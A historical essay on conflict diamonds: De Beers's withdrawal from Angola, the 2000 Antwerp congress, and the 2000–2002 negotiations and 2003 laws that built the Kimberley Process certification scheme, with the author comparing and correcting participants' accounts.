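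By the end of 1999, De Beers had decided to attach to all its diamonds a statement that they were free of conflict stones, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of Canada* (2000), a summary of Fowler's remarks after the congress. De Beers also required its main customers to accept a code of conduct. As late as July 2000, Maclean's wrote that De Beers was going to offer consumers written guarantees, so the promise may have reached shops some time after it reached dealers.

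The UN Security Council's Panel heard that these steps had made UNITA's diamonds harder to sell and lowered the price UNITA could get. The claim makes economic sense, because without De Beers, UNITA had to sell to smaller dealers who could demand a discount for the risk. The army's advance cannot easily explain a lower price, because losing mines left UNITA with fewer diamonds to sell, which would normally raise the price of each stone. But the Panel had only about four months of evidence and gave no prices. Dealers may also have wanted a larger discount because UN investigators were asking questions about them. The later UN monitors heard that some of De Beers's own clients had kept buying from UNITA.

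### What De Beers stood to gain

De Beers's decision may also have been good business. Most of its mines were in places where it could easily document the stones' origin. Its competitors included dealers who bought from thousands of diggers and often could not say where a stone had been found. If customers began to demand proof of origin, De Beers could supply it at little cost and many of its rivals could not. Certification might also shrink the uncontrolled supply that De Beers had been paying to take off the market.

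The best evidence for this view comes from the industry. Runci told Congress in September 2000 that only one or two companies could track diamonds from the mine to the customer, and that a law requiring this would bring them "considerable advantage". He did not name them, but De Beers was the obvious candidate. Some jewellers were already using the company's name to reassure customers. Jeremy Pinn, who sold diamonds in Cape Town, told Espelund that he dealt with the problem of conflict diamonds by buying everything from De Beers, and that certification was a good selling point.

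Leaving Angola probably cost De Beers less than it would have a few years earlier. Its managing director, Gary Ralfe, said in May 1998 that Angola's diamond output had fallen since 1996 and would fall further because the area that had produced two thirds of it was exhausted.

None of this proves that De Beers supported regulation to gain an advantage. Runci, speaking for the World Diamond Council, which De Beers helped fund, argued against the kind of law that would have helped De Beers most. A worldwide certificate would also give every lawful parcel the same status, making De Beers's private guarantee less distinctive. Bone said openly that the company's commercial and moral motives could not be separated. De Beers probably had less to lose from certification than most dealers, which helps explain why it moved before they did.

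### The Antwerp congress

The World Diamond Congress opened in Antwerp on 17 July 2000, two weeks after the Security Council banned rough diamonds from Sierra Leone. *Vanity Fair* and *Newsweek* had just run features on conflict diamonds, and delegates arrived to find an article on "Africa's Death Gems" in the *International Herald Tribune*. Global Witness had threatened to step up its campaign if the industry did not meet its demands. The congress was normally a quiet gathering of traders and manufacturers, but this one drew journalists, campaigners and politicians as well as some 350 delegates. Rapaport, a diamond price and news service, reported in *World Diamond Congress* that Fowler, Tony Hall and the British minister Peter Hain all spoke.

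The International Diamond Manufacturers Association, which represented companies that cut and polish stones, did not want conflict diamonds to dominate coverage of the meeting. On the first day it announced its own plan, which went further than most campaigners had asked. It had shown the plan to Global Witness in advance but gave the larger World Federation of Diamond Bourses only a few hours' notice. The federation's leaders were surprised, according to JCK, but decided within hours that they had little choice and signed. Smillie, who watched the discussions, called them "a real bun fight".

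The joint resolution of 19 July started from the position that nobody could tell where a single rough diamond came from, but that officials could keep track of parcels. It had four main parts:

- Exporting countries would seal each parcel of rough diamonds and record it in an international database, and importing countries would accept only sealed and registered parcels.
- Countries that imported polished diamonds would accept them only from countries that had these controls on rough stones.
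- Every country would make it a crime to trade knowingly in conflict diamonds.
- The trade associations would expel offenders, and banks, insurers and shipping companies would stop doing business with them.

The industry could carry out only part of this itself. A trader expelled from the bourses would lose access to many buyers and sellers, so expulsion was a serious threat. But Peter Meeus, head of Antwerp's Diamond High Council, said it would need "facts and figures", not just rumours. The UN Panel had also found that Antwerp's dealers didn't expose one another. Border controls and criminal penalties required laws in more than 50 countries. The industry had therefore promised mainly to accept regulation and help governments design it.

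Common rules would also ease each city's fear of losing trade to a laxer one. Fowler told journalists that Antwerp worried about Tel Aviv, and Tel Aviv about Bombay.

Campaigners praised the plan. Smillie said he had never seen an industry change so fast, and Yearsley said no system could be perfect but expected this one to work. In Amnesty International's *Joint press statement by civil society organisations* (2000), eight groups and coalitions welcomed the resolution and asked for definite progress by mid-September. They also wanted independent monitoring of the diamond trade, a role for campaigners in settling the details, and emergency action against diamonds that the Sierra Leonean rebels were selling through Liberia.

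### The World Diamond Council and the American bills

The congress created the World Diamond Council to turn the resolution into a working system and represent the industry in talks with governments. Eli Izhakoff, a former president of the bourses' federation, became its head. Mining companies, including De Beers, contributed almost $1 million, according to Global Policy Forum (2000). The council first met in Tel Aviv on 7 September, a week before the campaigners' deadline.

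Six days later it asked the United States Congress to put off any law on conflict diamonds until ministers from more than 30 countries had met in London that October. Runci told a House subcommittee that a law requiring jewellers to state the origin of each polished diamond was bound to fail, because traders sorted, mixed and resold polished diamonds so often that a stone might pass through a dozen hands before reaching a shop. Rough diamonds were easier to follow because gem-quality stones came from 22 countries and seven countries did most of the cutting. Runci therefore wanted governments to control rough diamonds at their borders, and the United States to admit polished diamonds only from countries that did so. The controls he proposed would end once the trade in conflict diamonds had stopped.

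His practical objections to retail labels were sound, since a shop could only have repeated its supplier's claims. But the request also meant delay, and campaigners lost patience. After several disputes over the best form of legislation, Hall and some American groups broke with the industry and announced the leaflets and protests at shops. In November 2001 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 6 for a bill on conflict diamonds, but the Senate never passed it, and Congress did not enact a law until 2003.

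### What moved the industry

Yearsley said on CNN the day after the congress that the industry had acted only because of pressure from campaigners. The resolution's supporters replied that they would not have agreed to such a large change unless they thought it was right. Both sides had reasons to claim the credit. Fowler, who had dealt with both, thought the momentum had come from within the industry as well as from campaign groups and the UN.

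The order of events rules out some explanations for De Beers's decision to leave Angola, but is less helpful on the Antwerp resolution:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1998 | Global Witness publishes *A Rough Trade* |
| August 1999 | The UN Panel starts work |
| October 1999 | De Beers stops most purchases of Angolan diamonds |
| October or November 1999 | Campaigners start addressing consumers |
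| November 1999 | Hall introduces his bill |
| January 2000 | Partnership Africa Canada publishes *The Heart of the Matter* |
| February 2000 | CNN broadcasts *Cry Freetown* |
| March 2000 | The UN publishes the Fowler Report |
| May 2000 | Governments, industry and campaigners first meet in Kimberley |
| July 2000 | The Antwerp congress asks for regulation |

De Beers left Angola five months before the Fowler Report, four months before *Cry Freetown* and a month before Hall's bill. It was therefore not reacting to any of them, though it may have anticipated them. The consumer campaign began too close to the decision to have influenced it much, although De Beers may have known the campaign was coming. The most likely outside pressures are therefore *A Rough Trade* and the UN investigation. The two were connected, because Global Witness published its findings first and, Bieri argues, the UN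 investigators then had to uncover at least as much as a small campaign group had.

These pressures all built up in the year and a half or so before the Antwerp congress, so their order cannot show which mattered most. The associations' behaviour is better evidence. The manufacturers showed their plan to Global Witness before they told the bourses' federation, which suggests they were very anxious to have the campaigners' approval. They announced it on the first day to influence press coverage. When Fowler addressed the delegates as chairman of a UN sanctions committee, he chose to warn them about consumers. This all points to fear of bad publicity as the main reason the wider industry acted that July.

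The Fowler Report added to this fear by publicly accusing Antwerp of lax controls and naming dealers there. It also gave the campaigners' claims the authority of the UN. But the Security Council had declined in April to create a blacklist, so delegates had little reason to expect UN penalties against individual dealers.

There is less evidence that American bills produced the resolution. Hall had introduced one eight months earlier and came to Antwerp, so delegates knew legislation was possible. But when JCK described what the industry feared from the United States that week, it wrote about the 60 organisations and their planned campaign, not about Congress. The bills seem to have mattered more afterwards. The World Diamond Council sent Runci to testify within a week of its first meeting, and he offered a worldwide system as the alternative to an American law. That gave the industry a reason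 to keep working on the system after the publicity from Antwerp faded.

The diamond industry's concentration explains how quickly it changed better than it explains when. De Beers had been just as dominant in 1992, when its chairman boasted to shareholders about buying Angolan diamonds. It could also have used its power to block reform. But once De Beers decided to cooperate, campaigners did not have to win over thousands of family firms one by one, a point Smillie later made in an article that Bieri quotes. De Beers could impose a code of conduct on its customers, and the two trade associations could commit most of the world's diamond centres in three days. But the smaller association forced the decision at Antwerp, and JCK's account does not mention De Beers telling it to.

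## From one country's certificate to a worldwide scheme: the negotiations of 2000 to 2002

When the diamond trade's associations asked for regulation in July 2000, governments had already started to discuss a worldwide certificate. On 11 and 12 May that year, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, brought officials, companies and campaigners together in Kimberley, the town where modern diamond mining began. South Africa organised the meeting with Botswana and Namibia. Belgium sent its foreign minister, and the campaigners who had been criticising Antwerp also attended. Delegates thought they could design a working system within months.

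Three participants have described the talks from different sides. Ian Smillie negotiated for the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, and Clive Wright led the British delegation from October 2000. Mark Van Bockstael, a geologist who had helped to design Angola's new certificate, became the industry's technical expert. Smillie's *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2005) and Van Bockstael's account for the World Diamond Council both treat the Angolan certificate as the model for the scheme. The three accounts differ on several dates, how long the talks took and whether anyone signed anything.

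### Why one country's certificate was not enough

The Security Council dealt with rebel diamonds one country at a time. On 5 July 2000 it adopted resolution 1306, which banned imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone until the country's government had an effective certificate of origin. Fourteen members voted for it and Mali abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides to Impose Prohibition on Imports of Rough Diamonds* (2000). Van Bockstael helped present the new certificate in Freetown on 12 October, and the first certified parcel left the country that month. But the rebels still held the best diamond fields and smuggled their stones out through neighbouring countries. Bangladesh's ambassador told the General Assembly in December that a single country's certificate, however good, would do little to stop the trade.

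The Council next turned to Liberia, one of those neighbours. In March 2001 it gave President Taylor an ultimatum in resolution 1343, which led to the ban on Liberian diamonds that May.

Smugglers could still use other countries. *The Kimberley Process* (Price, 2003), a legal study of the draft scheme, reports that the Central African Republic officially exported 400,000 carats of diamonds in 2000, while Belgium alone recorded imports of 900,000 carats from there. The gap shows how easily diamonds could be given a false origin, but it doesn't measure rebel sales, because some of it was probably ordinary tax evasion. Price also cites a finding by the UN's Angola monitors that nobody had intercepted a single parcel of embargoed diamonds anywhere. In December 2002, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) stated that the sanctions on Angola, Sierra Leone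 and Liberia had not kept conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade.

A universal certificate would make relabelling harder, because stones passed off as Zambian would need a Zambian certificate. But most diamonds pass through a trading centre between the mine and the cutting factory. India, which cut nine in ten of the world's diamonds, told the General Assembly that it bought rough stones only from the traditional trading centres and none directly from Africa. Dealers in those centres mixed stones from several countries, so a certificate naming one country of origin would have been useless for many of India's imports.

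The negotiators therefore changed what the certificate had to state. A Kimberley certificate names the country of origin only if all the stones in the parcel come from one country. For every parcel, it states that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with" the scheme. A trading centre can truthfully certify this only if it checks incoming diamonds and tracks them afterwards. Producing countries would have to trace stones from the mine to the point of export, and other countries to document them from import to the cutting factory or re-export. Every government would then rely on controls in countries it could not inspect, which is why monitoring became the most bitter dispute in the talks.

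### The industry's draft and the General Assembly

Britain had already tried to interest the main trading countries in a worldwide certificate. On 28 June 2000 it brought together officials and industry representatives from Belgium, India, Israel and the United States, who agreed to study whether such a certificate was feasible, according to *International Certification to Combat Diamond Smuggling Gains Momentum* (Zagaris, 2000).

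In September the World Diamond Council produced a draft system of export and import controls. Van Bockstael, its lead author, drew on the import confirmations that Belgium was already sending to Angola. The industry thus supplied the first detailed proposal for its own regulation. This saved time and meant that governments began with a plan based on border paperwork, which the trade had already said it could accept.

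Ministers met in Pretoria on 21 September. In their statement, they asked for a simple scheme that would not overburden governments or small producers, and said that governments should look into creating an intergovernmental body to monitor compliance. Kumalo (2000) sent the statement to the General Assembly in *Letter dated 21 November 2000 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*.

Five weeks later, the plan no longer included that body. At a London conference on 25 and 26 October, 36 governments, the European Commission and the World Diamond Council discussed the industry's draft. Their communiqué, printed in *London Conference Tackles Global Diamond Certification* (2000), asked only for "appropriate arrangements to help ensure compliance" that respected states' sovereignty. Campaign groups had not been allowed to take part. Global Witness' *Missed Opportunities at London Conference*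 (2000) complained that the communiqué contained no treaty, timetable or independent verification, and that it relied on national systems that had already failed.

On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 55/56 without a vote. The resolution, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (UN General Assembly, 2001), lists seven elements of a future scheme, taken almost word for word from the London communiqué. They include basing the scheme mainly on national certificates, setting minimum standards and seeking the widest possible participation. The Assembly encouraged the Kimberley countries to admit more states and asked them to report back within a year.

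The December 2000 resolution was only a recommendation. Smillie quotes it as urging implementation "as soon as possible", but the Assembly used that phrase in a second resolution, in March 2002, not in the first. This small error makes the first resolution sound more forceful than it was.

### How long the talks took

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May 2000 | First meeting, Kimberley | Outline of a worldwide certificate |
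| 5 July 2000 | Security Council resolution 1306 | Ban on uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone |
| September 2000 | Industry draft; ministers meet in Pretoria | First detailed proposal; agreement to start talks between governments |
| 25–26 October 2000 | London conference | Seven elements of a scheme |
| 1 December 2000 | General Assembly resolution 55/56 | UN endorsement |
| February 2001 | Windhoek, Namibia | Formal negotiations begin, with October as the target for finishing |
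| March 2001 | Security Council resolution 1343 | Ultimatum to Liberia, followed by a diamond ban in May |
| July 2001 | Moscow | Agreement in principle on the basic elements |
| November 2001 | Gaborone, Botswana | Ministers choose an "international understanding" |
| March 2002 | Ottawa | Agreed text, with weak monitoring |
| 5 November 2002 | Interlaken, Switzerland | Ministers adopt the scheme |
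| 1 January 2003 | Launch | Certificates come into use |

Smillie says the scheme took 40 months to develop, but his own dates give a shorter period. Slightly less than 30 months passed between the Kimberley meeting and the one in Interlaken, and the scheme started two months later. Forty months from the Kimberley meeting would run to September 2003, so he may have been counting the work on monitoring that followed the launch.

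*The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Wright 2012) says that governments first came together in 1999 and signed the scheme in 2003 after three years of negotiation. But Smillie and Van Bockstael both start their accounts in May 2000, and Wright did not join the talks until October 2000. The scheme took effect in 2003. Wright also dates the World Diamond Council to 2001, although it was already writing proposals in September 2000. Van Bockstael's chronology fits the documents best, including its count of two years and one month from the General Assembly's resolution to the launch.

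The talks ran a year over schedule. Campaigners publicly complained about the delay at a meeting in Brussels in April 2001. Bieri quotes Andrew Bone of De Beers, who later wrote that the industry and the campaigners were "united in their frustration" with governments. The talks were delayed partly because they succeeded in attracting more countries, and each newcomer had to catch up before the talks could move on.

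### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

According to Smillie, the United States, Russia and China were at first hostile to the idea because they worried about the workload, the cost and the regulation of trade. Wright, by contrast, names the United States as one of the six governments that led the effort from the start.

American behaviour supports parts of both accounts. The United States supported a worldwide certificate and co-sponsored the resolution. Its ambassador to the UN, Richard Holbrooke, told the General Assembly in December 2000 that the world's response to conflict diamonds had been "weak and inadequate", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures to Weaken Link* (2000). But the government objected to a rule against trading with outsiders, which was one of the rules that would make countries join. American officials feared that it might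 break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid a member to ban another member's goods.

Russia was the world's second-largest diamond producer and treated its production and trade figures as state secrets. Its delegate warned the General Assembly that hasty action could destabilise the market and hurt producing countries. Yet Russia hosted the talks in July 2001 and brought its own model certificate.

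There is less evidence about China, which had a growing polishing industry. Wright recalls that some authoritarian governments disliked negotiating with campaigners and did not want rivals looking into their state-run diamond businesses, but he does not name those governments. By March 2002 China was willing to co-sponsor the General Assembly's second resolution.

None of the three insiders fully explains why these governments came to agree. The most likely reason is that the draft would stop members from trading with non-members. Once enough other countries had joined the talks, a government with a diamond industry could lose more by staying out than by accepting extra paperwork.

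### A treaty or a political understanding

Campaigners wanted a treaty because it would give governments legal duties towards one another. Global Witness called for one in October 2000, and Egypt asked the General Assembly for an international convention five weeks later. The campaigners had some reason for optimism, because Angola Peace Monitor's *Conflict Diamonds Being Squeezed* (2000) had described the Pretoria meeting as a step towards a "binding intergovernmental agreement".

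Most governments preferred a voluntary arrangement. Many hoped to use existing laws rather than pass new ones. A treaty would also have needed ratification in each country, which could have delayed the start by years while the wars continued.

The wording became less binding as the drafts progressed. In a 2001 working document of the Kimberley Process, each participant "undertakes" not to let rough diamonds leave without a certificate. That November, ministers in Gaborone said that the scheme should rest on an "international understanding". The March 2002 text from Ottawa told participants what they "should" do. Price points out that the Ottawa text avoided words such as "shall", "obligations" and "enter into force", which lawyers look for in a treaty. In the final version, reproduced in *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the participants "recommend" its provisions.

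Bieri writes that it was already clear by the beginning of 2001 that the scheme would be voluntary. The working document suggests this was less settled, since negotiators were still considering much firmer wording later that year.

The lack of a treaty made fairly little difference to diamond traders, because almost every serious participant had to pass laws to apply the scheme, and most of these laws provided for fines or prison as well as confiscation. A dealer in Antwerp could go to prison for breaking the scheme's rules even though no treaty required Belgium to follow them. The lack of a treaty mattered more when a government was itself dishonest or careless, because other members had no legal means of making it comply.

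### Talks outside the United Nations

Wright says that governments, industry and campaigners rejected "with equal enthusiasm" early attempts to have the UN run the negotiations. They expected long arguments among diplomats who knew little about diamonds. India's delegate reminded the General Assembly that most UN members had no diamond industry. Each of those members could still have slowed the talks or tried to trade its support for something else.

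The Security Council was not a suitable place for the negotiations either. It could ban diamonds that threatened peace, but it had no mandate to write general rules for a lawful trade, according to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*. The interested states therefore negotiated among themselves and sought the General Assembly's approval in 2000 and 2002. Officials working on UN sanctions attended some meetings as observers.

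Wright probably exaggerates how united everyone was. Egypt wanted all countries to take part as equals, and Global Witness was asking for a treaty in the same month that Wright joined the talks. Treaties usually came from the UN, though they did not have to.

Meeting outside the UN made it easier to include companies and campaigners. Many delegations kept the same people throughout, and Wright recalls that they could often solve a problem with one phone call to another capital. He calls this the first negotiation in which governments, industry and campaigners dealt with each other as equals. The campaigners were not treated as equals at first, since the London conference admitted the industry but excluded them. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness told Bieri that some governments had threatened to stay away from one meeting if his group came.

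The industry's representation was also less equal than it looked. According to Wright, officers of the World Diamond Council did the talking while De Beers's staff sat quietly in the second row and decided matters during the breaks. He thinks the company used this influence to get other firms to accept the scheme. Van Bockstael's account, published by the council, does not mention De Beers's role.

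### Who could join

The United States wanted to admit any government that applied. Campaigners wanted to keep some out, because UN investigators had accused the leaders of Burkina Faso, Togo and Liberia of trafficking in conflict diamonds and breaking sanctions. A certificate from such a government could make rebels' diamonds legal to export.

*The Kimberley Process* (Smillie 2002), a paper arguing for stronger monitoring, used the United Arab Emirates as a test case. The country mined no diamonds, but Belgium's recorded diamond imports from it rose from $4.2 million in 1998 to $149.5 million in 2001. Under the Ottawa text, the Emirates could join by declaring itself "willing and able" to meet the requirements, and nobody would check that declaration unless the full membership decided to raise the matter.

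There were also good arguments for open membership. Smugglers could move diamonds through any country left outside, at least until members enforced the rule against trading with it. Openness would also help with the WTO problem, because a country that could join whenever it met the standards would have less reason to complain of discrimination. The 2001 working document combined open membership with vetting. It offered admission on a "non-discriminatory basis", but only after all existing participants agreed that the applicant could meet the requirements. The final agreement dropped the vetting.

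China, like the campaigners, supported a credentials committee, but for a different reason. According to Smillie, it wanted a way to exclude Taiwan but never said so. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes its membership in organisations of states. Wright says that Taiwan was active in the diamond trade and an important partner for Shanghai, and that persuading China to take part alongside Taiwan took a great deal of political effort.

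Taiwan is not listed as a participant at the Moscow meeting of July 2001 or in the Interlaken declaration. If its representatives took part in the negotiations, they must have attended other meetings or come without being listed as a delegation. Taiwan's status mattered because a scheme closed to outsiders would cut off its diamond dealers unless members found some way to include them. In March 2002 the negotiators still had not agreed on the definition of a participant. Taiwan was probably one reason, though they also had to settle the status of the European Community, which would take part on behalf of its member states.

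Because membership was open, Burkina Faso was among the governments that adopted the scheme at Interlaken. It had told the General Assembly that it neither produced nor traded diamonds and had joined the effort because of the accusations against it. The United Arab Emirates also attended.

### Independent monitoring

Campaigners asked for regular, independent checks of every country's controls. Smillie remembers that most governments that spoke on the subject rejected this outright, while many others kept quiet or said the time was not right. One exception was Botswana, whose economy depended on diamonds. In March 2002 it urged negotiators to create a "credible international monitoring structure", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2002). Botswana had well-run mines and would suffer badly if customers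 lost confidence in certificates from elsewhere.

The text agreed in Ottawa a week later allowed review missions only where there were credible signs of serious non-compliance. The country concerned had to consent to the visit and to the mission's size, membership and terms. Participants and observers were to keep discussions of compliance strictly confidential, so campaigners who learned of a problem inside the scheme were expected not to publicise it.

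Governments gave cost, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty as their main reasons for refusing more. On cost, Smillie replied that a levy of 0.1 per cent on rough diamond shipments would raise over 79 million dollars a year. That would require shipments worth 79 billion dollars, more than ten times the value of the rough diamonds mined annually. His figure is too high unless the average stone crossed a border about ten times. A levy on one year's production would have raised about 7 million dollars, which could still have paid for many inspections.

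His answer on commercial secrecy was stronger. Accountants already audited diamond companies without publishing their secrets, and he wanted inspectors to examine governments' control systems, not individual dealers' books. But the campaigners had not always made this clear. Wright recalls disputes over inspecting and auditing the industry's books, and in 2003 the campaigners still had to reassure Israel that they did not intend to go through its dealers' accounts.

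One head of delegation objected on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that no international agreement had compulsory monitoring. Smillie pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for intrusive inspections, and to the mandatory airport security audits that 187 countries had accepted that same March. Governments could agree to inspections voluntarily, as they agreed to issue certificates. Both examples show that monitoring was possible, but governments accepted it to protect themselves from weapons or hijackers. Few of the governments at the Kimberley talks faced a comparable danger from conflict diamonds.

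The industry offered a system of warranties, in which sellers would promise on each invoice that their diamonds were conflict-free and auditors would check the records. The system was voluntary and did not cover companies outside the World Diamond Council. Days before the Interlaken meeting, Global Witness's *Time is Running Out* called it so general that it was "virtually worthless".

The US Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, also found the scheme weak. In February 2002 they reported that it was not based on an assessment of where the risks were greatest, according to the campaigners' newsletter Other Facets (2002). In June they warned that the scheme risked giving "the appearance of control" while conflict diamonds still got through. This was useful support for the campaigners because the auditors had no campaign of their own and took account of governments' concerns about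 sovereignty and sensitive data.

### Trade and production figures

Campaigners had more success with statistics. They insisted that each country report its production and trade so that others could check its exports against their own import records. Comparing such figures exposed the Central African Republic's missing 500,000 carats without anyone having to inspect a mine or interview a smuggler.

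Belgium, which already published its diamond trade figures, supported the idea. Other governments worried about commercial secrets, and Russia could not legally release its data. In March 2002 Canada still listed the collection, accessibility and comparability of figures among the unsettled issues.

The final agreement required trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months, within 60 days of the end of each period. Smillie describes a central website where participants and observers could compare them. This gave campaigners evidence they had previously had to piece together themselves. Governments probably found reporting easier to accept than inspections, since they kept control of what they reported. But a country that invented exports could still be caught, because its figures would have to match what its trading partners had recorded.

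### Consensus or voting

Wright says the participants decided early on to work by consensus and never regretted it. Consensus reassured governments that a majority could not impose rules on them, and he says it gave campaigners' views the same weight as everyone else's.

The 2001 working document relied less on consensus. Participants would decide matters of substance by consensus but procedural matters by simple majority. More importantly, if a majority thought that a country had failed to fix a serious problem, any participant could stop recognising that country's certificates. Other governments could have shut out a dishonest exporter without its agreement. The document also provided for a secretariat with a budget and staff to analyse the statistics.

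The final scheme adopted neither idea. It had no secretariat, staff or budget, and decisions needed every member's agreement. Some governments feared that a permanent office would start making decisions that belonged to the members. Each year a different country would chair the scheme and do much of the administrative work at its own expense.

Smillie disliked this outcome at Interlaken but had come to see its advantages by 2005. He thought that in the early days votes might have led countries to gang up on one another, and an important member might have walked out. By 2009 he had changed his mind again and, according to Bieri, asked for "a voting system instead of a vetoing system" because members were blocking action against countries that broke the rules. His two judgements are largely compatible, since consensus helped to bring reluctant governments in but also let them stop the scheme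 from acting against them once they had joined.

### The bargain at Interlaken

Ministers adopted the scheme on 5 November 2002. IDEX Online's *Interlaken Declaration On The Kimberley Process* (2002) lists 35 states and the European Community. Some reports, including one from the industry, give a total of about 50 countries, which makes sense if one counts the Community's fifteen members separately.

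The documents support Smillie's claim that nobody signed the scheme, although Wright and Bieri both say that governments did. The declaration uses the words "We adopt", the scheme itself only makes recommendations, and neither is written as a treaty to be signed. Smillie also says that delegates joined by raising their hands, which is a little too simple, because the declaration lists six countries, including Japan and Thailand, that only intended to become participants by the end of 2003.

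Ministers described the result quite differently. Mlambo-Ngcuka told reporters that the scheme would "bind everyone" in the diamond trade. The Swiss economics minister, Pascal Couchepin, called it a partial solution and said that "we must trust those governments", according to DW's *Diamond Scheme Nears Completion Amid Skepticism* (2002). He expected public opinion to punish cheats, which came close to admitting that the campaigners would have to do much of the monitoring.

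The campaigners knew the text was weak. Earlier that year Smillie had written that a scheme without proper monitoring would create a "false sense of security" and let conflict diamonds continue to enter the trade. The final text still did not provide for regular monitoring, and it demoted campaigners and industry, who had been full participants in the talks, to observers. Global Witness, Partnership Africa Canada, Amnesty International, Oxfam and others still welcomed the launch, but their statement, Global Witness' *NGOs Cautiously Welcome The Launch Of Kimberley Process* (2002), said that they remained "deeply concerned" about monitoring.

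Smillie explains that the campaigners saw only two choices, to accept the agreement and try to strengthen it from inside or to leave for good. Almost everyone in the room disliked some part of the text, and reopening one clause would have invited governments to reopen others. He believed that a walkout would probably have destroyed the process and led to the consumer campaign that the industry had feared since 1999. The campaigners feared it too, because a collapse in diamond sales would have hurt hundreds of thousands of miners and polishers in poor countries who had nothing to do with the wars.

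This made their strongest threat hard to use. Their position may also have been weakening because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone were over by November 2002, which would have made it harder to interest the public in another campaign. Smillie does not give this reason.

The agreement also gave the campaign groups terms they could not easily have won again. They had the statistics, and any country that stayed out would lose access to the legal diamond trade. Wright suggests a less noble motive too, that the groups saw the issue as a way to secure future funding. That may have kept some of them interested, but it does not explain why they accepted this text, since a public break with the governments could also have attracted donors.

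Wright recalls that some campaign groups outside the room accused Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada of "selling out" by accepting the decision, though the others eventually went along with it. The two groups had accepted on the private condition that governments make progress on monitoring and statistics. Smillie thinks that without it they would probably have left.

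## How the 2003 scheme shut non-members out of the trade

The agreement ministers adopted at Interlaken gave campaigners little of the monitoring they wanted, but it contained one rule with economic force. It asked each participant to ensure that "no shipment of rough diamonds" was "imported from or exported to a non-Participant". Customs officers enforcing the 1998 sanctions had to work out whether a parcel came from Angola, but this closed trading rule let officers in a participating country refuse any parcel from outside the group without knowing anything about the stones.

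### A lawful shipment, step by step

The Council of the European Union attached the scheme's founding text, known as the core document, to its regulation of December 2002. To illustrate the rules in both, suppose that in September 2003 a licensed exporter in Luanda sells 15,000 carats of Angolan rough diamonds, worth 4.5 million dollars, to a dealer in Antwerp.

Under the scheme, Angola should have internal controls that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, but the core document leaves most of their design to each government. An annex recommends licensing every mine, small-scale digger and dealer, requiring dealers to keep daily records for five years, and routing cash purchases through banks. The scheme therefore only made recommendations about the unlicensed digging and buying that had let UNITA's diamonds into certified Angolan parcels.

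The exporter then takes the parcel to the Angolan office that issues certificates. The certificate has a unique number, an expiry date, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight, the value in US dollars and the number of parcels. It names Angola as the country of origin because all the stones come from there. An official validates it, and the diamonds travel in a sealed, tamper-resistant container. The annex also recommends that Angola email the details to the Belgian authorities in advance.

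In Antwerp, Belgian officials check the seal and the certificate. EU law let each member state choose whether to open every container or only those selected through risk analysis. If the certificate is missing or someone has broken the seal, officials must detain the shipment, though they can release it later if the fault was an honest mistake and the importer corrects it.

Belgium should then confirm the parcel's arrival to Luanda, giving the certificate number, the weight, the number of parcels and the names of the traders. This extended Belgium's existing practice with Angola to all the scheme's members. The scheme's main text treats confirmation as a standard duty, but the annex recommends it only "where applicable and when requested".

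Both governments also include the shipment in their quarterly statistics. They report its weight in carats, its value in dollars, and how many certificates they issued or received, so a forged certificate may show up later as a mismatch between the two countries' figures.

The Antwerp dealer could now mix the stones with others and sell them to a factory in India. To export them, the dealer needed a European certificate, which required "conclusive evidence" that the diamonds had entered the EU lawfully. A member of an approved diamond association could provide this with a signed declaration. To be approved, the association had to make its members keep invoices for three years, have an independent auditor check them, and expel anyone who seriously broke the rules. Part of Antwerp's control system therefore still relied on dealers' own declarations, although an auditor might later catch a false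 one.

The stones leave the scheme when the factory polishes them, because the rules cover only diamonds that are unworked or roughly shaped.

The core document closed one gap that smugglers had used in the 1990s. It defines an import as entry into any part of a country's geographical territory, so dealers could no longer treat the free trade zones at Swiss airports as outside Switzerland. However, EU governments could certify rough diamonds that were in the EU before the controls began, and those stones then counted as compliant. Some amnesty was probably unavoidable because nobody could have documented old stocks properly, but it allowed any UNITA diamonds still held in Antwerp to enter the lawful trade.

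### How a recommendation became law

The core document only recommends these steps, for the reasons that shaped the negotiations. *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, a page on the scheme's website, describes the Kimberley Process as "not, strictly speaking, an international organisation". The scheme's rules became enforceable when governments wrote them into their own laws.

The EU adopted its regulation on 20 December 2002, twelve days before the scheme's launch. Under the core document, participants "should" require a certificate, but the regulation prohibits the import of rough diamonds without one. It applied directly in every member state. Each state set its own penalties, which had to be severe enough to deter offenders and deprive them of their profit.

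The regulation also listed the scheme's participants, and only their certificates were valid. The European Commission could amend this list on information from the scheme's chair, without asking governments to pass a new law. If the participants dropped a country, the Commission could make its certificates invalid at every EU border by removing it from the list.

The U.S. Congress's *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), which became law on 25 April, similarly required the president to ban the import and export of all rough diamonds outside the scheme. Anyone who deliberately broke the rules faced a fine of up to 50,000 dollars and ten years in prison. The secretary of state would decide which countries counted as participants. The president could also exempt a country for up to a year at a time if it was making progress towards joining or if the exemption served American interests. These exemptions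 gave the United States a legal way to trade with countries outside the scheme, which a treaty might have ruled out.

The American ban could apply only while a World Trade Organization (WTO) waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in effect. The WTO granted a waiver on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to 1 January, according to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003). Later extensions ran to the end of 2024, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a request for another extension on the WTO's agenda that December. The president's order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Clean Diamond Trade*, started the ban on 30 July 2003, seven months after the scheme's launch. The order excludes changes made to the scheme after 25 April 2003, so other governments could not change American rules by amending the core document.

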